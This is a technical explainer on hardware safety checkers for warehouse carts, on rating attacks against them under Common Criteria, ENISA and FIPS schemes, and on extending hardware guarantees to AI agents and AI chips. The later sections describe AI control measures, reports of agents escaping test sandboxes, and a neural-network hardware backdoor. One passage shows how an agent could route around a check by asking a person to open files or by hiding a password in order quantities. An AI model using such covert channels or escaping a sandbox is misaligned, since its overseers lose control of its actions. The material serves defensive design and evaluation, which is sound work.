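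The cart needs a way to stop that works without any key. Its spring-loaded brakes and the wall rule use no secrets, so both keep working after the keys are erased. The tamper circuit should cut the current that holds the brakes open, switch off the motors and erase the keys, all at the same time. Erasing a short key takes far less time than the half second the cart needs to stop, and a delay would only help the attacker. The circuit should also burn a fuse that keeps the motors off until the manufacturer has replaced the module, since otherwise someone could restart them by switching the cart off and on again.

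The chip should erase the keys it uses to sign attestations and authenticate messages, but it can keep public keys, because they aren't secret. If it derives a key from its memory pattern, it has to erase both the working copy and the record of how the cells correspond to the key. Otherwise it will derive the key again the next time it starts.

Machines such as drones and pacemakers should not stop abruptly. They need a backup controller that works without secret keys, so that a drone can land or a pacemaker can keep pacing at a steady rate after the rest of the chip has lost its keys. The tamper circuit must not be able to erase the backup controller's program or settings.

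False alarms are another reason to treat the sensors differently. If each of two hundred carts had one false alarm every five years, the warehouse would lose a module about every nine days. A voltage dip or an unusual temperature should therefore only stop the cart and log the event, and the cart can restart once the reading is normal. If the dips keep recurring, the cart should stay parked until a technician examines it. A broken mesh or light inside the housing is much less likely to have an innocent cause, and justifies erasing the keys immediately.

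## Testing and rating the protection

A buyer cannot test a claim that the cart's checker is "tamper-proof". A testable claim states which part it covers, who the attacker is, what access they have and for how long. It also states what counts as a successful attack. For the cart, a supplier could make two such claims:

- Remote claim: someone with full control of the main processor, for as long as they like, cannot change the wall rule or turn the wheels without the checker's approval.
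- Laboratory claim: a laboratory that owns several carts cannot, within a month, make one break the wall rule while its module still produces valid attestations.

A single successful attack refutes either claim. The laboratory claim excludes an owner who replaces the sealed module with an ordinary motor driver, because that cart can no longer attest. A buyer who also wants the cart to be undrivable without its module has to ask for that separately.

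Buyers should also read what a certificate assumes about the device's surroundings. The evaluation manual of Common Criteria, an international system of security certificates, lets evaluators set aside attacks that the surroundings prevent. For example, they may ignore tampering if only authorised people can reach the device. A certificate based on that assumption is of little use when the person tampering is authorised, such as a warehouse manager who wants faster carts.

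### Scoring an attack

The Common Criteria manual, *CEM:2022* (2022), defines attack potential as the effort an attack takes. To measure it, the evaluator gives each attack points for five factors and adds them up.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to two weeks, 4 for up to a month, then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for two, three, four, five and six months, and 19 for anything longer |
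| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the device | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

Restricted knowledge is information that the manufacturer shares under a confidentiality agreement, and critical knowledge is information that only a few individuals have. The window of opportunity covers how long the attacker needs access and how many devices the attacker needs, since some attacks destroy several devices before succeeding. If guards would catch the attacker before the attack could finish, the evaluator treats the attack as impossible and gives it no score.

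The manual's example is a numeric code of at least four digits. A four-digit code has 5,026 possible values when repeated digits and simple sequences are ruled out. The device allows 60 guesses an hour, so an attacker needs about 42 hours on average. A layman can do this with no special equipment, and the attack scores 1 point under the manual.

The total measures how capable an attacker has to be, and so determines which of five levels of vulnerability testing (VAN.1 to VAN.5) the device can pass.

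| Total | Attack potential needed | Levels the device can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | VAN.1 and VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Up to VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | Up to VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | All five |

The rating names are easy to misread. An attack that scores 21 points has "High" potential, but a device it defeats resists only attackers with "Moderate" potential and fails VAN.5. A supplier who advertises a "High" result should say whether that rating describes a successful attack or the device's resistance.

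Evaluators still use these tables. Combitech's *Current certifications*, a test laboratory's list, includes evaluations with 2026 certificate numbers under the 2022 manual.

### Rating the cart's checker

If the designers have removed every connection that could bypass or change the checker, there is no successful remote attack to score. The evaluator can check this by repeating the separation tests with a tester in full control of the main processor. Common Criteria requires a record of each test that is detailed enough for someone else to repeat it. A buyer should ask to see that record, because finding no attack is weak evidence if the tester spent only an afternoon looking.

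Suppose the designers left one connection in place, the calibration line from the main processor to the motor driver. The table scores a remote attack through that line and three attacks by a laboratory that owns several carts. The points come from the published table, but the amounts of effort are estimates, and a real evaluator would have to check them by trying the attacks.

| Factor | Remote, through the calibration line | Laboratory swaps the module | Laboratory forces the approval lines | Laboratory rewires the chip |
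|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | One month: 4 | One week: 1 | Two months: 7 | Three months: 10 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 | Several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3 | Sensitive: 7 |
| Window | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 | Bespoke: 7 |
| Total | 13 | 4 | 20 | 32 |
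| Potential needed | Enhanced-Basic | Basic | High | Beyond High |

In the remote attack, an expert finds a flaw in the radio software and learns the motor commands from a confidential service manual. This attack scores 13 points, so the cart can pass only VAN.1 and VAN.2. If the expert publishes a program that carries out the attack, anyone can use it within a day and the total falls to 0. Removing one wire prevents the attack.

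The laboratory's easiest attack is to swap the module, which scores 4 points. If the supplier claims that the cart always obeys the wall rule, this attack succeeds and the cart passes no level. Under the laboratory claim, the attack doesn't count, because the cart loses its attestation. The easiest remaining attack is to cut into the sealed module, get past its tamper sensors and hold the checker's two approval lines at "approve". It scores 20 points, so the cart can pass VAN.4. The 32 points for rewiring the chip don't raise the rating, because an attacker would choose the easier way in.

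A small change in one factor can change the result. If the laboratory needed one month instead of two to force the approval lines, the attack would score 17, and the cart could pass only VAN.3. The attack would also refute the laboratory claim, which allows a month. Common Criteria says that its values are not mathematically proven, and that weaknesses that are hard to exploit separately may be easier to exploit together. A buyer should therefore ask for each factor's score and the reason for it, since the total doesn't show these judgements.

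A rating also becomes outdated as attack tools get cheaper and researchers publish new flaws. Under the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022), evaluators should repeat their search of public vulnerability databases if the search is at least 30 days old when they finish the report. A warehouse that keeps its carts for ten years should also repeat the search regularly.

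### European ratings for chips and sealed devices

The general table adds the time needed to find an attack to the time needed to carry it out. The difference between the two matters to someone with two hundred carts, because an attack that takes months to find may take only an hour to repeat on each cart.

For smartcards and similar chips, the European Union's certification scheme therefore gives separate scores for finding an attack and for repeating it. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, contains the rules. The evaluator assumes that whoever finds the attack writes instructions for a different attacker to follow. If finding the attack reveals a secret key that all the devices share, repeating it earns no points. This is a good reason to give each cart its own attestation key, because an owner who extracted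 a shared key from one module could make every cart with a swapped module appear genuine.

ENISA also classifies equipment by price. Tools that cost up to 10,000 euros are standard, those up to 200,000 euros are specialised, and anything more expensive is bespoke. A workstation for voltage glitching, which briefly disturbs the power supply and can make a chip skip a test, is standard. A high-end focused ion beam, which can cut and add wires inside a chip, is bespoke. But if one result works on all two hundred carts, a 400,000-euro machine costs only 2,000 euros per cart.

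Another set of rules, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), covers devices in protective enclosures and fits the cart's module more closely. Mao (2025), in slides on security evaluation, uses these rules to rate an attack on a device that accepts only signed software. The device gives different error messages for different kinds of faulty software, so the attacker can guess where its signature check might be weak. The attacker then disturbs the supply voltage during the check so that the device accepts a forged program. The same method might work on the circuit that checks signatures for the cart's braking setting.

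Mao gives 14 points for finding the attack, which takes more than a month, and 14 for repeating it, which takes a day at most. The total of 28 means the device resists attackers with moderate potential. In the general Common Criteria table, 28 would be enough for the highest level, so readers can interpret a total only if the supplier names the table.

Buyers should also check the individual scores. Mao gives 2 points for the expertise needed to repeat the attack, but ENISA's table gives 1 for a proficient attacker and 3 for an expert, with nothing in between.

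ENISA expects the tests on a new smartcard chip to take about three person-months. Evaluators estimate the time for longer attacks from partial results instead of carrying out every attack in full. They may also use samples with some protections turned off to find weak spots faster, but they have to account for that advantage in the score.

### What FIPS 140-3 covers

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the chips, boards and programs that store keys and use them to encrypt or sign data. It has four levels of physical security:

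| Level | Main physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts |
| 2 | An opaque housing or coating that shows visible signs of tampering |
| 3 | A strong housing or hard coating. If it has a cover or door, opening it erases the keys. The module also has to pass tests at abnormal temperatures and voltages or protect itself against them |
| 4 | Sensors that detect penetration from any direction and trigger erasure, active protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages, and protection against deliberately induced faults |

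These requirements suit the part of the cart's module that holds the attestation key. They don't cover the wall rule, which uses no keys, unless the supplier puts it inside the certified boundary. The laser scanner and the wheel sensor would normally be outside that boundary. Even if the wall rule is inside, the standard tests whether the module protects its secrets, not whether it brakes the cart in time, so a module can meet Level 4 by erasing its keys while the cart keeps moving.

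Each certificate comes with a public security policy that describes the boundary. A buyer should check whether the checker, the motor driver and the brake circuit are all inside that boundary. The levels describe required features, not how long an attack would take, so a Level 3 certificate cannot replace an attack-potential rating.

### Safety certificates and security certificates

Suppliers may also present a functional safety certificate. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety functions, and ISO 26262 is the version for road vehicles. Both standards cover random hardware failures and mistakes in the specification or design.

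For chance failures, IEC 61508 sets limits according to a safety integrity level (SIL). A checker that works continuously must have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours at SIL 2, and fewer than one per ten million at SIL 3. If a warehouse has two hundred carts that each run for 4,000 hours a year, the fleet runs for 800,000 hours a year, so these limits allow up to 0.8 dangerous failures a year at SIL 2 and at most one in about 12 years at SIL 3.

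A design mistake has no such failure rate, because every cart contains it from the first day. The standards therefore specify how engineers should work, such as having independent people review the design and tracing each test to a requirement.

These methods are valuable, but the probabilities they produce don't apply to an attacker. Two copies of a checker are unlikely to fail in the same hour by chance, but someone who has learned to force one approval line can force the other a minute later. The Triton malware reprogrammed controllers sold for safety functions up to SIL 3. IEC 61508 calls for a security analysis where malicious acts are reasonably foreseeable, but it leaves the details to separate security standards. A security evaluation may show that nobody can change the braking figure but not that the figure is right, so the buyer needs evidence of both.

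ISO has also begun to cover AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, discusses AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that supervise AI-controlled equipment. The cart's wall rule is a conventional function, so a safety assessor can examine it like any other circuit without certifying the network. Because a technical report gives information and sets no requirements, a supplier can't be certified to TR 5469. ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, deals with AI in road vehicles.

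### Reviewing a circuit as a product of software

Engineers write the design for an FPGA checker as code, and software tools turn it into a circuit. The finished checker has no program that runs one instruction at a time, but *Review Guidelines for Field-Programmable Gate Arrays in Nuclear Power Plant Safety Systems*, a 2010 study by Oak Ridge National Laboratory for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, warns against assuming that this makes FPGAs simpler than software. The study's foreword calls them "fundamentally complex software designs implemented by hardware engineers".

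The tools can also remove protection that the designers intended. To save space, they simplify the circuit and look for parts that do the same job. The foreword mentions several projects that had problems because the tools were misused or removed redundancy.

The cart's checker has two copies of the wall rule, and both must approve before the brakes release. A design tool may merge the copies because they always give the same answer. A single fault could then send a false approval down both lines. Testing every combination of readings and settings would not reveal the merge, because one copy gives the same answers as two. Engineers can instead inspect the finished circuit for two complete copies. In a test version, they can then disable the comparison in one copy and confirm that the other still blocks unsafe commands.

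The study advises reviewers to examine the supplier's design process and tools and the documents for the particular device. They should also look at how the device can fail, including workarounds for faults that engineers found too late to correct properly. It recommends that the regulator have its own tools so that its reviewers don't have to rely on the supplier's results. For the cart, the buyer's laboratory should get the source code, tool versions and tool settings, rebuild the circuit, and compare it with the supplier's. It should also test the result of each later design step, even if the supplier has a formal proof of the original design.

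According to the study, even a fairly simple FPGA design usually has too many possible states to test completely. The wall rule can be tested completely, but the counter for missing commands and the circuit that checks signatures store state from earlier events, so they need other tests or a proof.

### Hardware trojans and tests on the finished chip

A complete test of the wall rule also assumes that the chip contains no hidden circuits, such as hardware trojans. A hardware trojan is a circuit that someone secretly adds to a chip during design or manufacture. It usually stays inactive until a rare trigger occurs, then changes an output, leaks a secret or shuts the chip down.

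*The Path to Fault- and Intrusion-Resilient Manycore Systems on a Chip* (Shoker, Esteves-Verissimo and Völp, 2023) explains that attackers can insert trojans, which are malicious circuits, before or after a factory makes the chip. Modern chips often combine blocks from several suppliers, any of which could be the source of a trojan. Attackers can also add one to a programmable chip later through its configuration.

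A trojan in the cart's checker could activate only after the checker receives two particular pairs of speed and distance readings in a row. At a million tests per second, engineers can test all 134 million pairs in about two minutes, but testing all 2^54 sequences of two pairs would take about 570 years. A trojan that counts hours of operation would also pass every test before delivery, and the failure it later causes could look like wear.

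Comparing the chip's wiring under a microscope with the intended layout can reveal an added circuit, but this is expensive and usually destroys the chip. Shoker and colleagues recommend building the same function in different ways, preferably with parts from different suppliers. The cart can do this cheaply by running the wall rule on two small chips from different manufacturers and releasing the brakes only if both approve. A trojan in one chip could still stop the cart, but it could not release the brakes by itself. Different engineers should also design the two chips with different tools, since a trojan in shared source code would end up in both.

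The control network also needs tests on the finished hardware. A 2026 attack called HAMLOCK used a model that passed tests when examined separately from the hardware but misbehaved on an altered chip, according to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*. Engineers should therefore record sensor readings from many drives, run them through the network on its actual chip and compare each command with a reference calculation. The cart's integer network should match the reference exactly, so even a difference of one unit is worth investigating. This test would probably miss a trojan with a rare trigger, which is another reason for the cart to have a separate checker.

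The warehouse should test all 200 carts, because a small sample could easily miss altered chips. If five carts contain an altered chip and engineers test 10 at random, they have a 77 per cent chance of testing none of the altered ones. A complete test of the wall rule with all four braking settings takes nine minutes per cart, or only 30 hours for the fleet. For larger products, where evaluators have to test samples, one error casts doubt on the whole set, even after someone corrects that error, according to Common Criteria.

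### Common failures and how to find them

Many failures are easier to find than a trojan, but the cart can have any of the failures in the table and still drive normally most of the time. Engineers should run the tests in a closed area with soft barriers.

| Failure | What staff may notice | How it shows in a test |
|---|---|---|
| A bypass line to the motors | Nothing | With the checker unplugged, the wheels still turn |
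| A sensor shared with the controller | The checker's distance always agrees with the controller's | A false distance from the main processor also changes the checker's distance |
| An open debug port | Nothing | After a normal start, a cheap adapter can read or change the memory |
| A gap at start-up | A slight jerk when the cart starts | During repeated restarts, the wheels move before the checker is ready |
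| Two copies merged into one | Nothing | Disabling one copy also disables the other |
| A delivered version that nobody tested | The certificate looks valid | The configuration's hash differs from the one in the test report |
| A checker that never trips | A log with no emergency stops | The cart hits a foam wall when the network commands full speed |
| A checker that trips too often | Frequent stops in empty aisles | The log shows many stops with nothing in range, then suddenly none |

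The start-up test is easy to forget. Under Common Criteria, evaluators examine how a device behaves when it starts, shuts down, recovers from an error or is overloaded, because its protection may be inactive at those moments. The cart should also pass its braking test while the main processor sends commands as fast as it can.

A log with no emergency stops doesn't show whether the checker works. The network may never have broken the rule, or the checker may have failed months ago. The only way to find out is to send the checker an unsafe command deliberately. If the warehouse tests each cart once a month, a failed checker goes unnoticed for about two weeks on average. A short automatic test at the start of every shift reduces this to a few hours. The cart stays parked during the test, and the checker receives readings that should make it refuse the command.

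Frequent false stops need a different test, because the checker may be working as designed. The cart checks the rule at least 100 times per second. If dust or a reflection causes one false refusal in a million checks, each cart stops needlessly about every 2.8 hours of driving. With two hundred carts in use, a false stop happens every 50 seconds, which is likely more than the staff will tolerate.

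The checker could wait for two refusals in a row before it brakes. This would filter out most isolated false readings, but the extra 10 milliseconds would add about 4 centimetres to the cart's stopping distance at full speed. It would not help much with a dirty lens, which can produce the same false reading many times in a row.

Common Criteria treats unreasonable instructions as a weakness in the product, including instructions that make security too much of a burden. If staff need ten minutes to restart a cart after each false stop, the evaluator should count that against the design instead of blaming the staff. The supplier should run a trial of several weeks in a working warehouse and record every stop, with the distance and speed at the time. The log should continue after the trial. If a cart usually has ten stops a week but has none after a service visit, someone should test whether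 its checker still works.

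## Applying hardware checks to large AI models and agents

Engineers can prove and test the cart's wall rule because it is a formula about distance and speed, 2d ≥ v². Suppose the warehouse adds an agent, a program in which a large language model chooses each step and uses other software to carry it out. The agent reads stock levels, orders spare parts, answers suppliers' emails and schedules brake repairs. It could also send customers' addresses to a stranger or persuade a technician to skip a brake test, and nobody has a similar formula for either harm.

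Much of the method doesn't depend on the formula. Engineers can still put a check on separate hardware, make that check the only route to whatever the agent acts on, and close the write paths to it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar arrangement for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose models. The model stays outside the trusted core, surrounded by a monitor and a verified backup controller, as in the Simplex architecture.

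They also warn that scale and specification are severe problems when formally verifying the large model itself. Specification is the harder problem for an agent, because someone has to state exactly what the agent must never do.

### Hardware that runs only proven programs

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the most ambitious proposal, which is that powerful chips should run only programs that carry a machine-checked proof that they follow agreed rules. Tegmark and Omohundro are concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they expect to surpass the best humans at hacking and deception. Even such a system cannot prove a false theorem, so they consider proof the strongest tool for controlling it and the only one that guarantees safety.

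The proposal has four parts:

- Proof-carrying code is a program that comes with a formal proof that running it will meet a given specification. George Necula introduced the idea in a 1998 thesis, for modest properties such as never mixing up types of data.
- A provable contract is a rule that secure hardware checks before it allows an action.
- Provably compliant hardware is a device whose operation such a contract governs.
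- A provable meta-contract limits how anyone may create or change other contracts, for example by requiring a vote.

Tegmark and Omohundro apply this to a terrorist group that uses AI to design and release a virus. The design program would not produce the virus without a proof that it was safe for humans, and the data centre's chips would not run an uncertified program. The DNA synthesis machine and the drones meant to spread the virus would also require proof of safety. The group would have to defeat all of these checks.

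The proven programs would generally not be neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro think the inner workings of language models are too messy to verify easily, and they admit that this part of their plan is controversial. They would use neural networks to discover useful methods, then have AI rewrite those methods as ordinary programs with proofs. People would still write the specifications, with help from AI. The proposal therefore offers little protection for a warehouse that wants to use an existing language model next month.

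### Why checking a proof is easier than finding one

Suppose the agent's ordering program may place ten orders a day of at most 50 euros each, and the warehouse wants proof that it never spends more than 500 euros. Testing every combination of whole-euro amounts would mean 51^10 cases, which would take almost 3,800 years at a million per second. A proof needs only one idea, that after *k* orders the total is at most 50k euros. The checker confirms it in three steps:

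1. Before the first order, *k* is 0 and the total is 0.
2. If the total is at most 50k and the next order adds at most 50, the new total is at most 50(k + 1).
3. The program stops when *k* is 10, so the total is at most 500.

Somebody had to think of the 50k, and finding the equivalent idea for a large program may take months. The checker doesn't need information about where the idea came from, because the three steps would be just as valid if a hostile AI had supplied it.

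Tegmark and Omohundro argue that finding a proof is harder than checking one because the number of possible strings of symbols grows exponentially with their length. With 50 different symbols, there are about 10^1699 strings of 1,000 symbols, but a checker only has to read the one it receives. They cite MetaMath, a system for formal mathematics whose proof checker is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. A trusted device that ran this checker would also depend on the Python interpreter and everything beneath it, unless the designer built the checker as a circuit.

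They expect AI to take over the search for proofs. They report that an OpenAI system proved 56.5 per cent of MetaMath's theorems in 2020, and a Meta system proved 82.6 per cent in 2022. Without such help, proofs about large programs take a great deal of work. They describe the proof of the seL4 kernel, a small operating-system core, as a gargantuan effort.

Even a perfect proof checker protects nothing unless the hardware around it also guarantees that:

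- The proof is about the program that runs. The chip has to compare the two itself, or an attacker could submit a proof for one program and run another.
- The specification is the approved one. If someone changes the limit from 500 euros to 5 million, a proof of the weaker rule passes.
- No other program can start. An open debug port or recovery mode would let an attacker skip the checker.
- The program cannot change after the check. Many agents write short scripts and run them immediately, and each script would need its own proof.
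- The circuit behaves as the proof assumes. A voltage glitch can break that assumption.

Tegmark and Omohundro compare the result to a law of physics, which software cannot break. The comparison is fair only if all five conditions hold, and no proof about the software can establish the fifth.

### Guarantee processors on AI chips

Other researchers want to check how people use AI chips, without proving anything about the models. Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" in *Part II* of a study for the British research agency ARIA. With these, a developer could show that a training run stayed below an agreed size without revealing how the model works. This evidence would be useful for a treaty between countries that wouldn't let each other's inspectors read their code.

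The design has two main components. A guarantee processor monitors the AI chip and checks the rules, and a secure enclosure protects both from tampering. Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add the guarantee processor's functions:

| Where the check runs | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit built into the AI chip or its board | Best access to data and hardest to disconnect | Needs the chip maker's help and takes years |
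| Separate part added to existing chips | Faster, and less dependent on the chip maker | Easier to disconnect |
| New firmware for processors already on the chip | Fast, and secure boot rejects unsigned versions | Needs the manufacturer's signature, and a voltage glitch may defeat the signature check |
| Software in a trusted execution environment | Fast, and outsiders can write it | Can show what ran, but cannot stop the owner from running something else |

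They estimate that built-in circuits would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in the most advanced AI work, from when a manufacturer starts. Even if a manufacturer had started in April 2025, when they wrote the report, the circuits would not displace older chips until the end of 2028 at the earliest. They wanted the system ready by 2027, so the other three options look better by their own figures.

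For stronger guarantees, they propose an "interlock", a part through which all data and instructions must pass to reach the AI chip. It works like the cart's checker, which is the only route to the motors. The easiest place to put it is the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre and which operators can replace. On an NVIDIA H100, about 3,000 gigabytes per second move between the chip and its memory, but only 128 travel towards the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the memory traffic would take computing power equal to 11 per cent of the chip's, compared with 0.5 per cent for the network traffic. However, an interlock on the network card can't monitor work that stays inside the server unless it can also read the chip's memory.

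The guarantee processor can also repeat a random part of the AI chip's work and compare the results. Petrie and Aarne suggest making it powerful enough to double-check one of the 192 computing blocks on an NVIDIA Blackwell chip. Checking one result in 192 would give it only a 0.5 per cent chance of catching a single false result. But if the chip reports a thousand false results, the processor has a 99.5 per cent chance of catching at least one, as long as the chip can't predict which results it will check.

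### Counting the computation in a training run

The most detailed example in Petrie and Aarne's report is a counter for the arithmetic operations that contribute to a model. Regulators use this number as a rough proxy for a model's capabilities. A large run uses thousands of chips, so the count has to follow the data:

1. Each chip restarts with empty memory. Its interlock creates a new identity and sets that identity's count to zero.
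2. As the chip works, the interlock adds its operations to this count.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock attaches its list of all the counts it knows.
4. The receiving interlock copies any new entries into its own list. Where both lists have an entry for the same chip, it keeps the higher number.

Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, B would send back a total of 3,000, which already includes A's 2,000. A would add this to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. With separate entries, A's list shows 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A list for a million chips takes only about 30 megabytes.

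A developer could try to get around the limit by saving a half-trained model and presenting it as outside data for a "new" run. The interlock could therefore require an auditor's signature for large amounts of outside data, or make the developer wait. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a wait of three months, reaching 10^27 would take ten runs with nine waits between them, or at least 27 months. (Petrie and Aarne count ten waits and get 30.)

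The addition is exact, but the numbers being added may be inaccurate. Petrie and Aarne assume that the interlock has an accurate count of the operations its own chip has performed, and suggest performance counters, the program code or power use as sources. If the chip's own counter is wrong, or someone has altered it, the interlock will pass on the wrong number.

### Enclosures and updates

The strength the enclosure needs depends on what the developer promises. If a developer promises only to report what its chips have done, tamper evidence may be enough. If the promise covers future use, the enclosure has to disable the chip when someone breaks in, because an owner who no longer cares about getting caught could otherwise open it and go on using the chip. Petrie and Aarne mention a burst of high voltage, tiny connections that permanently change the circuit, and a reactive material that burns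 the chip. A designer can consider such methods in a data centre because disabling a chip there doesn't cause a moving machine to crash.

Heat makes the enclosure difficult to build. An AI chip can give off 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to flow through the enclosure without leaving a path for an attacker's tools. An enclosure around a whole rack of servers is easier to design than one around each chip, but an attacker who opens it gets access to every chip inside. Technicians would also have to open it more often for repairs.

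The rules in the guarantee processor will need changing as AI develops. Petrie and Aarne would have the processor accept an update only if *k* of *n* named parties have signed it, for example four of five governments. A small adjustment within a fixed range could need fewer signatures than a new program. This resembles the two-of-three rule for the cart's engineers, but the parties here may be rivals, and each may want to stop the others from adding a secret way in.

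### Keeping the trusted parts off the AI chip

A circuit inside the AI chip is hard to remove, but also hard for anyone except the chip maker to inspect. If the chip maker is in one country and the buyer in another, the buyer has to trust a design it can't see. The opposite approach uses a few simple trusted parts outside the AI chip, and doesn't rely on seals or signing keys alone.

The simplest version is a small device on the network cable that records hashes of the traffic. Petrie and Aarne propose several measures for guarantee processors in general that would suit this device. The parties could use FPGAs, whose configuration anyone can audit. They could also run the same check on processors from different manufacturers, as with the cart's two checker chips.

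Inspectors can recheck the work itself to avoid depending on one secret key. In a method that Petrie and Aarne take from earlier research, secure hardware stores hashes of the AI chip's memory at random moments. An inspector later asks for two of the memory snapshots, along with the program and data that led from one to the other. The inspector checks the snapshots against the stored hashes and can repeat that part of the work on a separate computer. Someone who has stolen a signing key could forge a certificate, but would still have to produce data that leads to the right result. Power measurements and cameras in the data centre give further evidence that doesn't depend on the key.

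This approach reveals more of the developer's work, because somebody has to see the snapshots. It is also better at detecting violations than preventing them, since repeating the work takes time. It is probably the better compromise for a treaty between rivals, because each side can build its own checking equipment. But a company that has to stop an agent before it deletes a database needs a check that acts immediately.

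### NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform

NVIDIA (2026) announced such a product, the Open Agent Safety Platform, on 28 September 2026. The company said it was responding to reports from several AI companies that agents had broken out of test environments and reached systems they should never have been able to reach. The platform has two parts. OpenShell is open-source software that runs each agent in a sandbox, a closed workspace with limited access to files, programs and networks. Sentry is a watchdog on separate hardware, and is unrelated to the weight-hashing method of the same name.

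Sentry runs on BlueField-4, a data processing unit (a chip that handles a server's network traffic and has its own processor and memory). In a second post, from October, NVIDIA (2026) explains that the agent's program runs on an ordinary processor and can reach the language model only through the BlueField-4. The agent needs the model for every decision, so it can't plan any further if that path is cut. Sentry inspects traffic in both directions and blocks requests that break the access rules. It also checks the memory of the agent's workspace for signs of tampering or misbehaviour, so it doesn't rely on the agent's own reports.

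An agent that takes over the main computer still has no direct control of the watchdog, as with the cart's checker. But a sudden stop can do damage. If Sentry cuts off the agent halfway through updating the stock records, the warehouse needs a way to restore the old ones.

Buyers can't yet judge several of NVIDIA's claims. NVIDIA's October press release says that Sentry is beyond the agent's reach and can quarantine an agent within milliseconds. The release also describes the whole design as available, but its small print says that many of the products and features remain in various stages. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* noted at the launch that there were few details behind the millisecond claim.

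Nvidia has published a test of OpenShell, summarised in Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*. Agents tried to get permission to change a protected software repository in ten 30-minute sessions and two two-hour sessions. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions on their requests and wrongly approved one request that included write permission. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent changed the repository.

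Twelve sessions without a successful attack are encouraging, but they are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 22 per cent per session. NVIDIA ran the test itself, and it covered the software sandbox, not Sentry. No independent test of Sentry appears to be public. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* ("NVIDIA monitors NVIDIA") says it is an open question whether Sentry can reliably detect all unwanted behaviour, and notes that the same company supplies both the hardware that runs the agents and the hardware that monitors them.

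A buyer can adapt the cart's separation tests by first switching off the BlueField-4. The agent should then lose contact with every model, including any outside model it could reach over the internet. Next, a tester with full control of the agent's server should try to change Sentry's rules. The test should also cover the computer that administrators use to set those rules, since Triton's attackers came in by a similar route.

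### Stating what "safe" means

The main objection to Tegmark and Omohundro's plan is that nobody can write "safe for humans" as a formal specification. In their DNA example, a machine can compare an order with a list of known dangerous sequences, and engineers can prove that it does so correctly. But proving that a new sequence is harmless would require a complete account of how it behaves in the human body.

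Tegmark and Omohundro reply that many useful rules are much easier to state, and that engineers should start with those. One example is that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. Proving this for real systems would prevent many attacks, so it is worth doing even if nobody ever defines "safe". But the warehouse's agent needs valid credentials for its job, so the proof would not stop it from misusing its access.

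Even a well-specified rule relies on a model of the world. Engineers can sometimes measure and monitor that model's assumptions, as the cart does with its brakes. But an agent's actions often depend on what people will do after reading a message, and there is no comparable way to measure that. Zheng and colleagues propose translating what a model perceives into explicit objects and relations that a checker can reason about. They add that this translation can lose information and that the checker shouldn't assume it is always correct.

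### What passes around the check

A hardware check can evaluate only what passes through it. An agent that is barred from opening the payroll files but allowed to send email can ask an employee to open them. It can also hide information in permitted actions. For example, if it can order between 1 and 256 bolts at a time, the quantity can encode one character of a password, so 16 orders can encode a 16-character password. At ten orders a day this takes two days, and every order is within the limits on access and spending.

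Designers can reduce such leaks by allowing fewer orders or only fixed pack sizes. With only four pack sizes, each order carries a quarter as much information, so leaking the same password takes 64 orders, or a week. Designers can't eliminate the leak without taking away the agent's choices, which are the reason for using an agent.

The corresponding problem for AI chips is that some may lack a guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne note that someone could divert chips before the factory adds a separate guarantee processor, which is one reason to build it into the chip itself. Older chips without one would also remain in use for years.

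### Who holds the keys

Tegmark and Omohundro want a worldwide standard under which powerful hardware won't run any program that doesn't meet the specification. Whoever writes the specification would decide which programs that hardware may run. A government could use that power to block a rival's research, and a company could use it against a competitor. More effective hardware would also make an unjust rule harder to get around.

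Petrie and Aarne's *k*-of-*n* signatures are meant to stop any single party from imposing excessive restrictions. If four of five parties must sign, any two can block an urgent correction, but if three are enough, three can impose a rule on the other two. Petrie and Aarne also allow an update to change who approves later updates, so a large enough majority could remove a member and keep control permanently. Requiring all five signatures for that kind of change would be safer, although a single party could then block it. Cryptography can enforce whichever voting rule the parties choose, but they must first agree on the rule and the members.

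### Attackers with a state's resources

Petrie and Aarne think governments can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, and say the cost per device is hard to estimate. When they wrote, only four devices on sale had the highest FIPS 140 rating. Nobody had publicly broken them, but that is weak evidence of what an intelligence agency could do in secret.

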